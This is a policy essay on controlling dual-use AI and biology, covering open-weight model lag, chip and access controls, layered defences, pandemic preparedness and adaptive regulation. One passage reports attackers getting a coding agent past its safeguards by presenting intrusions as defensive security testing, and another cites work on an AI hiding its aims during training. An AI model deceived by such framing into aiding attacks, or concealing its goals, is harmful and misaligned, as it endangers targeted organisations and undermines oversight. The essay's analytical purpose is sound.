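Some companies publish their model weights, so anyone with enough chips can run those models without training their own or getting the company's permission. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett says a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that openly released models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, an open model may have it within a year, long before a small group could afford to train its own.

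An average lag can hide important differences between tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In one part, models tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times in ten. On another test, based on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, the most capable closed models took full control in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

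The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have found those models less helpful for hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, four days after the test results appeared. Nobody can withdraw published weights, because thousands of people may have copied them. Singh reports that Chinese developers now worry that the United States will ban their open models, but a ban would not remove existing copies.

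### Restricting access to closed models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private has more control over its use than one that releases them, because it runs the model on its own computers and can filter requests, check who is making them and close accounts. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got past the agent's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing, but Anthropic detected the campaign that September. If the group had run an open model on its own chips, no developer would have been monitoring its use.

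By 2026, governments as well as developers were deciding who could use advanced AI models. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including those inside the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. The department also authorised release to certain trusted partners, which could let selected users work with a model that the public cannot use.

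The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a closed model within days, much faster than it can recover smuggled chips. It also shows that such an order can be crude. Allied governments now have a reason to use open models, including Chinese ones, because nobody can withdraw them. In November, BIS formally removed a separate control on exporting model weights that had been part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

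### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states in much the same way as they guard nuclear material. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal has three parts:

- "Compute security" means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check data centres, and officials would confirm the destruction of old chips. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone took it to the wrong country.
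- "Information security" means protecting model weights and research from theft, and agreeing internationally not to publish the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.
- "AI security" means training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, and giving sensitive abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop terrorists from stealing models, but they consider stopping a superpower implausible. In most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send talent abroad. The proposal depends on China's cooperation instead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not want terrorists to have such models either, just as the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

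Toner accepts that terrorists might cause a catastrophe with AI, but thinks that trying to keep a fixed capability from them indefinitely would fail. As the capability became cheaper, officials would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, which would threaten people's freedom and still miss some of the chips. She supports modest delays, such as keeping new models private for a while, because they give society time to prepare.

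The two positions overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and want governments to use the delay to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Much of the remaining dispute is about how long the delay would last and how much surveillance it would justify. Chip tracking could be useful for several years if *r* is near 3 and China stops its companies from publishing dangerous models, but most of the benefit would disappear within months if *r* is near 60 or one company publishes the weights.

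### Whether the window is closing

In August 2026, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty on superintelligence, argued that governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide that they want to. He is concerned with a frontier target, since he wants governments to be able to stop developers from training new models that could cause a catastrophe. He lists 15 ways in which this could become impossible or much harder. He considers four of them reversible, such as governments refusing inspections; six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to untracked owners; and five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

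A dangerous model would be hard to contain even if its developer never released it. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Barnett therefore thinks preventing training is much easier than controlling a model afterwards. He also warns that nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments could pass a point of no return without noticing.

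Barnett recommends inexpensive preparations, including a register of chips, tamper-resistant location tracking and limits on exports of chip-making equipment. He also wants small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, because large data centres are easier to monitor. Governments could take these steps without committing to halt AI development later. But the steps would do little about better training methods, which researchers continue to publish and which he ranks among the irreversible dangers. Keeping restraint possible for more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on research, which would not be cheap or easy to enforce.

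The argument is also hard to test because there is no visible point of no return. No present measurement could settle whether the window closed years ago or will stay open for decades. Still, chips are concentrated in relatively few large data centres today, and registering them now would be far easier than finding them after resale.

### What four years can reveal about durability

Four years is too short to tell a durable control from a fragile one, so even a perfect record since 2022 would have been weak evidence of durability. A control with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 96% chance of lasting four years, and one with a 15% chance of failing each year would still have a 52% chance. Over fifty years, the first would have a 61% chance of lasting and the second about one chance in 3,400.

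Officials have been slow to respond when companies find a way around a rule. BIS took about three years to close the gap that the October 2023 rule had left for renting. In that time, the computation needed for a fixed capability would have fallen 27-fold if *r* was 3, or a thousandfold if it was 10. Nuclear suppliers took even longer to respond to India's 1974 test, but the cost of making plutonium did not fall a thousandfold while they did so.

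Technology caused only some of the changes to the rules. The decisions to drop the Diffusion Rule and allow H200 sales were political, and the November 2026 rule may not last either. BIS's announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China has threatened to retaliate. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month. American manufacturers need those minerals, so China also controls a chokepoint.

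## Layered controls

Supporters of layered control want to combine several measures, so that whoever gets past one may still run into another. They accept that every measure has gaps. Chip controls, for example, cannot withdraw a model that a company has already published, and a company that filters requests to its own model has no influence over anyone else's. Engineers call the layered approach "defence in depth", or the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in a stack of slices seldom line up. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), people already use versions of it in nuclear reactors, aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity, where failure has severe consequences and nobody can predict every threat.

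### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker must get past three layers, and each stops 90% of attempts. If the layers work independently, the share of attempts that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A single barrier would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to do as well. But over a thousand attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation changes if one event can disable all the layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If *c* is the probability of such an event, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the layers' separate chances of failing, the share that gets through is

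*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

If a common cause of failure occurs 1% of the time, about 1.1% of attempts get through, eleven times as many as without it. An attacker would have an even chance of success after 63 attempts instead of 693. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, applies the same reasoning to two barriers and concludes that even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk.

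Adding another layer of the same kind barely helps. A fourth layer that also stops 90% of attempts but shares the common cause of failure would cut the total only from 1.1% to 1.01%. Halving the probability of the common cause would cut it to 0.6%, and adding a fourth layer immune to the common cause would cut it to 0.11%. Engineers therefore try to build barriers that use different technologies, signals and power supplies.

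Layered controls on a dual-use technology may all fail together because they rest on the same mistaken assumption. Iraq, for example, enriched uranium with electromagnets, a method it was believed nobody would still use.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judged whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend would fail under the same seven conditions, such as an AI system learning early in training to hide its aims. The three cheapest techniques, which all rely on feedback about a model's answers, would all fail under the same five conditions, so combining them would add little protection. Debate between AI systems and direct adjustment of a model's internal workings made a better pair, because at least one of the two would hold up under six of the conditions. These judgements are tentative and not based on tests,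 and nobody has shown that the pair would work together in practice.

### Suleyman's case for containment

Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft AI, proposed the best-known layered scheme in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He thinks containment looks impossible because inventors cannot control how others use their work, companies want profits, and governments want military strength and prestige. By his count, 24 general-purpose technologies have already spread around the world. Attempts to stop the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, a weaving device, all eventually failed, according to P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*.

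Four features make the new technologies harder to contain than most, as Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) explain in their review of the book:

- They are "omni-use", so a restriction on harmful uses also affects a great many useful ones.
- They improve very quickly, which Suleyman calls hyper-evolution.
- They have asymmetric effects, because a small group can do damage that once took an army.
- They are increasingly autonomous, so they can act with less human supervision.

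Nuclear weapons mostly lack these features. They have one main purpose, remain expensive, and require scarce materials. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) adds that a technology is easier to contain if people have a good substitute, as they did when governments banned the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. It also helps if the technology gives little strategic advantage, which he thinks is true of chemical weapons but not of AI.

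Suleyman says containment must nevertheless be possible, because he expects uncontrolled spread to end in catastrophe and total control to end in dystopia. His argument is a reason to try containment, but it doesn't show that anyone will succeed. He thinks regulation is essential but insufficient, because officials prepare for dangers they can foresee and each country fears falling behind its rivals. He therefore proposes ten steps, starting with engineers and moving outward to the public.

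| Step | Main proposals | What it aims to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | A research programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, and a reliable off switch | Accidents and loss of control |
| 2. Audits | Outside experts who test systems and try to break them | False or untested claims of safety |
| 3. Choke points | Limits on advanced chips and other scarce supplies | Spread that outpaces regulators and defences |
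| 4. Makers | Critics who help to build the technology | Safeguards that come too late or do not work in practice |
| 5. Businesses | Companies whose legal structure combines profit with a social purpose | Commercial pressure to take risks |
| 6. Governments | In-house experts, licences and new taxes on capital | Officials who cannot understand or enforce the rules |
| 7. Alliances | Treaties and an international AI audit body | Races between countries, and gaps between national laws |
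| 8. Culture | Open discussion of failures | Repeated mistakes |
| 9. Movements | Public pressure for controls | Leaders who ignore the danger |
| 10. Coherence | Coordination of the other nine | Gaps, and measures that work against each other |

An interview summary, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, describes the tenth step differently, as not relying too much on delay and looking for a new, fairly stable balance. Suleyman accepts that containment would require some censorship, because he believes "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path". His scheme therefore conflicts with much of academic science, and partly with his own eighth step.

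### Delay, detect, defend

The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt has proposed a narrower scheme with measurable targets. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people had the training to build a virus from its published genetic sequence. He thought they could not yet start a new pandemic at will, because nobody had identified a virus that would reliably cause one. But researchers were looking for such viruses in animals so that health officials could prepare for them.

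Esvelt argues that publishing these discoveries would do far more harm than good. He assumes a 1% chance each year that someone would deliberately release a given virus once its danger was public, or about one expected release per century. The same virus would have less than a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic in that century, because animals carry over a hundred suitable viruses for every one that causes a severe pandemic. Identifying it would therefore kill about a hundred people for every one it might save. The 1% annual chance of release is a guess, and if the true chance were 0.01%, identifying the virus would cause about as many deaths as it prevented.

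The delay measures are meant to keep this knowledge, and the DNA needed to use it, away from people who would cause a pandemic. Esvelt proposes a "pandemic test-ban treaty" against the few kinds of experiment that show a virus is dangerous enough to cause one. He thinks it could work without catching every violator, because results are easy to fake, so nobody would believe a hostile group that announced some. The treaty would only have to stop reputable scientists from doing the experiments and publishing the results. Laboratories would also need insurance against contributing to a disaster above some threshold, such as ten million deaths, so that insurers would price the risk.

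Esvelt also wants every supplier to screen DNA orders. He aims to cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, which could still leave up to 300 of the 30,000 people able to get the material. Threats of punishment might restrain governments and some extremists, but not people who want to cause mass death. He therefore expects that delay will only buy time for other defences.

For detection, laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from major airports every day. Computers would look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common, so nobody would need to know in advance which germ to look for. Esvelt put the cost at under $1 billion a year for all 328 American ports of entry, or tens of millions for a basic worldwide network. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak found ten days earlier would be about a tenth of the size.

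For defence, Esvelt wants comfortable respirators for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare, roughly a tenth of the population. Supplying a seventh would cost less than $300 per person. He does not rely on vaccines because governments were aiming to have one within 100 days, and the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of the United States in that time. The target is to block every infection. This is extremely demanding because somebody in a small room with measles patients might breathe in up to 10,000 infectious particles, and a very good filter would still let through between one and six. Esvelt would add germ-killing lights to the respirator to deal with those.

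He also proposes overhead lamps that emit short-wavelength ultraviolet light, which does not seem to penetrate living skin or the eye. The target is to kill more than 90% of germs in the air and on surfaces within seconds. Killing 90% takes a dose of one or two millijoules per square centimetre. At the time, the more permissive of two leading safety guidelines allowed skin to receive 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. A lamp that spread that dose evenly over eight hours would take one or two minutes to kill 90%, so the target depends on studies showing that people can safely tolerate more. Nobody had yet tested how much the lamps reduce the spread of disease among people.

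Lamps and masks can end an outbreak without stopping every infection. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, and lamps prevent half of those infections and masks half of the remainder, each patient infects 0.75 people on average and the outbreak shrinks. For a disease as contagious as measles, with about 15 infections per patient, the layers together would have to prevent more than 93% of infections.

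Some of these measures depend on each other. *Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a later paper from Esvelt's group, distinguishes a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which fear of a deadly disease keeps essential workers at home, from a "Stealth" pandemic, in which a virus infects most people before anyone falls ill. In a Stealth pandemic, nobody would put on a respirator without a warning, so respirators and detection would not be separate layers. If each worked 90% of the time, the pair would work only 81% of the time. The lamps would work without a warning, which makes them a better second layer.

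*The Four Pillars* proposes a similar combination and adds rapid medical treatment. It favours defences that work against any germ, because the Soviet programme explored too many kinds of biological weapon for anyone to prepare for each separately.

### When the layers share a government or a company

About half of Suleyman's steps depend heavily on governments, which would fund safety research, require audits, restrict supplies, regulate companies and sign treaties. A government that lost interest could weaken all of these at once. In 2025, for example, a new American administration unsettled the rules on DNA screening, pathogen research and AI chip exports within months.

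Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes Suleyman acknowledging that governments already face declining trust, inequality and polarised politics. Khooshabeh and Underwood think he still relies too much on the nation-state, since no country can contain technologies that almost anyone can use. They want governments to give up some sovereignty, but this raises the same difficulties as a world authority.

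A more practical approach is to include measures that people would want even without government action. Esvelt estimates that common infections cost American employers about $2,000 per worker each year. If the germicidal lamps he proposes proved safe and effective, companies might install them to save money and keep using them after a change of government.

Companies can also cause several layers to fail at once, since a few of them build the leading AI models and would carry out several of the steps. When Suleyman urged containment in 2023, his company was planning models up to 100 times larger than the leading ones at the time. Asked about this in an interview, he said that the danger came from the spread of powerful models, not from training them at that scale, and that others would build them anyway. A reader of the interview objected that with only four or five companies in the race,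 a chief executive could at least try to coordinate a slowdown. If every company reasons as Suleyman did, the layers that depend on voluntary restraint will fail together.

### Attackers who look for the gap

Accidents happen when gaps in every layer of control line up by chance, but an attacker can search for a way through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that layered defences are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because they focus on accidents and malfunctions. It recommends including controls outside the AI model, such as limits on the materials an attacker would need.

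An attacker who learns from failed attempts can get through layered controls in far fewer tries. Suppose an attacker facing the three 90% layers can tell which one stopped each attempt and can reuse whatever got past the earlier ones. Each layer then takes about ten tries, so getting through all three takes about 30. An attacker who learned nothing from failure would need about 1,000.

Defenders can make this search dangerous by investigating failed attempts. If each failure carries a 10% chance of arrest, the attacker who learns has about a 15% chance of getting through all three layers before being arrested, and the one who doesn't has about a 1% chance. This is why Esvelt opposes DNA-making machines that store the list of forbidden sequences internally. Someone could copy the list and test disguised sequences in private as often as they liked. He wants the machines to check sequences against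 a list on an outside server, where it can be updated and kept secret.

### Who answers for a failure

Additional layers can make people less careful. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards might reduce security for three reasons. A new guard could be a traitor who helps attackers get past the others. Each guard might also work less hard, expecting a colleague to notice trouble. Finally, managers who felt safer might take more risks.

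Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested further drawbacks of adding guards, such as damage to their sense of belonging to a valued team. He cited interviews indicating that some of these problems had occurred at American power plants. But he pointed out that such arguments show only that managers must think carefully about how many guards to have, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

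The same problem could easily arise in biology. A DNA company might approve a doubtful order because it assumes the customer's safety committee has checked the experiment, while the committee assumes the company screens for anything dangerous. Giving each organisation a specific duty and testing it with disguised orders would show which one had failed. This would cost money, and companies might resist publishing the results.

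### Whether ten steps make a plan

In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of Suleyman's proposals naive. They think the comparison with Apollo confuses two kinds of problem, which the economist Richard Nelson illustrated with the moon and the ghetto. Enough money and engineering can put a man on the moon, but they are not enough to end poverty, because people disagree about its causes and remedies. Mitcham and Fuchs expect international AI safety to resemble poverty more than a moon landing.

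They also ask who would carry out the plan. Suleyman often writes that "we" must act, but he admits that no such group exists and proposes building one. Mitcham and Fuchs find his steps on governments and treaties more realistic, since European and American lawmakers have begun to act, but they doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. Brad Worley, an American air force captain, calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Coming Wave*, though he accepts them as a starting point for discussion. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* considers the steps generally sensible.

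Suleyman does not rank his ten steps, and few of them have a target that would show whether they had succeeded. Nobody can estimate how much protection would remain if three of them failed. Still, he said that nobody had a plan yet, and a list of neglected work is useful even if some of it proves impossible. Esvelt's scheme is easier to judge because he gives costs and performance levels, although he too relies on governments to negotiate a treaty and buy equipment for an emergency that may never come.

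### Replacing the layers

The main advantage of a layered system over a single control may be that officials can replace one part while the others keep working. Suppose each of three independent controls lasts ten years on average and takes a year to replace. Each is missing about one-eleventh of the time, and all three are missing at once about one year in 1,300. If replacement takes five years, each is missing a third of the time, and all three are missing at once one year in 27. Five years is realistic for nuclear controls, which governments took four to six years to repair after India's test and the discoveries in Iraq.

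A layered system could therefore last for generations even if none of its parts did, but only if somebody kept noticing which parts had failed and quickly replaced them. A permanent institution with that job could count as a durable solution. The nuclear regime comes closest, although it divides the work among the IAEA, the exporting countries and various alliances. Nobody has the job for AI or biology. Until somebody does, the layers are continuing measures rather than a durable solution. Suleyman writes that people will have to walk his narrow path "forever from here on out".

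Esvelt is more optimistic about biology, where he thinks the right defences could make civilisation "virtually immune" to catastrophic misuse. His lamps and filters might last longer than most controls because they work against germs nobody has yet identified. A designer may be able to alter a virus so that a vaccine no longer works, but would probably find it much harder to make one that survives intense ultraviolet light. Building owners would still have to replace the lamps, and governments would have to maintain their stocks of respirators through decades when nobody needed them.

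## Adaptive controls: delay, revision and resilience

Officials who expect every control to fail eventually can plan for its replacement by deciding in advance when to review a rule, who may change it, and how to limit the damage if a dangerous capability spreads before the rule is changed. This approach, called adaptive control, resembles von Neumann's long sequence of small decisions, but its supporters allow for some of the decisions being wrong. They try to keep mistakes small and notice them early.

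The main difficulty is timing. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described it in 1980, and Genus and Stirling review his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. Its design would have been easy to alter in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later, when both were well known, whole cities depended on cars.

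### Decisions that are cheap to reverse

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He favoured "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and correct before they do much damage. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American Space Shuttle. He also thought competition narrows choices, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design instead of exploring others.

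Applied to AI, his advice favours keeping a new model's weights private over publishing them. In biology, it favours delaying publication of a dangerous method, because a journal can reverse a delay but can't take back what readers have already learned.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge said people lack. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy recommends developing several versions of a technology and ensuring that some are easy to correct.

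His objection is fair for cars but weaker for many dual-use technologies, because people can often recognise an irreversible step without predicting its consequences. They can know in advance, for example, that published model weights cannot be recalled or that a released microbe may reproduce.

The dilemma is also less severe in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares it with about forty years of regulation, mostly of environmental and safety risks. Governments often managed new technologies well when the harm came through a familiar route, such as smoke from burning fuel. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organisations could build several layers of safety into equipment and training. They had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people behave, and broad capabilities that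 are hard to define. AI presents at least the last two of these difficulties. Regulation also tended to catch up only after the harmful activity had grown. That delay is tolerable when damage builds up slowly, but not when it is sudden or permanent.

### Whether regulators revise their rules

The simplest way to apply Collingridge's advice is a review clause, which requires officials to examine a law after a set period. The European Court of Auditors (2018), in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, found such clauses in 32 of 34 recent laws from four departments of the European Commission. But the Commission completed 69 of 85 reviews late, with an average delay of just over a year. Of 77 reports, the European Parliament reacted to 17 within six months of receiving them and the Council of the EU to 27, although they may have used others later.

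A review held on time can also change nothing. In November 2013 the Commission reported that laboratory tests might understate what cars emitted on real roads. An official assessment for a new emissions law two months later took no account of the warning. In September 2015 the "Dieselgate" scandal revealed that Volkswagen had programmed cars to behave differently during tests.

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives for reviewing existing rules. Only five both committed an agency to reconsider its policy and gathered new evidence to do so. Another six had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened.

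The best of the five was the review of air-quality standards that Congress required every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines and started several reviews only after it was sued. Even so, as studies linked the finest particles to disease, regulators shifted their focus from all airborne dust and soot to particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later to those smaller than 2.5. The prospect of a review gave scientists a reason to do those studies and funders a reason to pay for them.

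A sunset date is a stronger device, because the rule ends unless somebody renews it. This can remove useless rules, but also useful ones by accident. An American programme for protecting chemicals from terrorists covered about 3,200 high-risk plants. It expired in July 2023 because one senator blocked quick passage of an extension that the House of Representatives had approved by 409 votes to 1. Inspectors lost their authority, and companies could no longer use the programme to check staff against the terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress still had not restored it. The main American law on dual-use exports also lapsed, in 2001, but presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

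With an updatable list, officials can change what a rule covers without rewriting the rule. How well this works depends mostly on who can block a change. The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists slowly because every member has a veto. McCray and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an international agreement with planned adaptation. A large majority of its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and they have done so several times. The new limits then bind every member without separate ratification. But refrigerants had substitutes and little military value, so the same voting rule might be unacceptable in a treaty on weapons.

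### What delay is for

Toner sees delay only as a way to give governments time to prepare for the day when anyone can use a dangerous capability. She calls the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a chip control or delayed release has failed if defenders do nothing with the time it gains, even if nobody circumvents it.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising the danger sooner. Suppose tests in January show that the best models will be able to help with a certain attack by July, and open models catch up six months after that. Defenders have a year to prepare. If the open release is delayed by three months, they have 15 months, and if researchers also recognise the danger six months earlier, defenders have 21. Toner therefore values experiments that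 measure how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens.

Her suggestions for cybersecurity include training the operators of power and water systems and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biology she mentions screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many germs. She describes these as illustrations, because she is not an expert in either field.

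Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can use, but none with machines more intelligent than their makers, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help with those.

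### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains where such preparations could take effect. It describes harm as a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Chip controls and filters on models act on the first two links. Adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the last three. The table applies this to two of the paper's examples.

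| Aim | A criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets | Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff contact details hard to find | Cooperate across borders to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defend against it | Train staff, flag suspicious emails and restrict access to sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses first |
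| Remedy the effects | Keep false documents among the real ones, to mislead whoever obtains them | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's ability to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether the responses work. They think resilience will matter more as models become cheaper, but note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

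It is hard to tell whether a country is resilient enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. When they tried this on Australia using public data, they found specific gaps, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies. But they had no standard for adequate resilience, so they could not say whether Australia was safe.

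The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that governments should rely mainly on resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They oppose drastic measures such as banning the release of open models, partly because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of the catastrophes that would justify them. Such measures would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody. And because a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, they think the recipient's email program is a better place to stop fraud than the model.

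The case for adaptive controls is convincing for fraud, where many small losses give defenders chances to learn. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, where the first successful attack could kill millions. Defenders' slow adoption of new technology may also favour attackers. A hospital has to test new software, train its staff and find the money, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it appears.

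### Building the defence first

A more ambitious version of adaptation would change the order in which technologies are developed. In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against the dangers. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, made this a principle for research funders. It distinguishes technologies that make another technology safer, those that defend against its harmful effects, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk.

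In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a related idea he called "d/acc", where "d" stands chiefly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". He wants inventors to move quickly on technologies that help people protect themselves, especially ones that do not give a central authority power over everyone else.

COVID-19 vaccines illustrate the idea in biology. Scientists had spent years learning how to stabilise a coronavirus protein for use in vaccines, partly because of MERS. Chinese researchers published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna began testing a vaccine in people about nine weeks later. The earlier research made vaccine development much faster, but about 300,000 Americans had died by the time US regulators authorised the first vaccines that December.

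The American research agency DARPA ran a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, the programs found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 61%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Finalists then released their programs publicly so that anyone could protect their own software, but attackers can also use them to look for targets, which shows why it is hard to accelerate only defence. Allan Dafoe's doubt about steering invention also applies here, because a funder has to predict who will benefit most from a tool before it exists.

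Even Buterin does not think acceleration would always be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Under his proposal, large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. This would give more time to prepare defences, but the bodies would have to be trustworthy and hard to capture.

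### Early access for defenders in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic put the adaptation buffer into practice. It withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and offered it first to organisations that maintain important software. About a dozen took part at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others received access. OpenAI gave vetted security teams a version of one of its models with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

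Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. But when Anthropic announced the programme, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. People still had to confirm each report, write a repair that broke nothing else, and persuade users to install it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and they could not suddenly do a hundred times as much work.

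By the end of April, the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release with safeguards, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber tests. How far open models lagged depended on the task. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The open model Kimi K3 succeeded once in July. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that the gap in breaking into company networks was closing within four months. The gap remained for taking over web browsers, which Kimi K3 never managed.

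Four months is enough only if people install repairs quickly. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a repair each month, about 6% are still exposed after four months. If it takes six months to reach half of them, 63% are. Large technology companies can update their own machines in days, but a waterworks may run equipment that nobody has updated for years. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many attacks the early access prevented.

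The programme was also fragile. In June, the Commerce Department's order cut off access for defenders in allied countries. Two companies and one government can run such a programme much faster than a treaty organisation could, but any one of them can end it.

### Where adaptation fails

Some dangers have no adequate defence. Nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack, and nobody knows how farmers or wild animals could live with a mirror-image bacterium. For technologies like these, delay helps only if it leads to a defence or an agreement not to build them. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, people will eventually develop such a technology, and resilience will not protect them.

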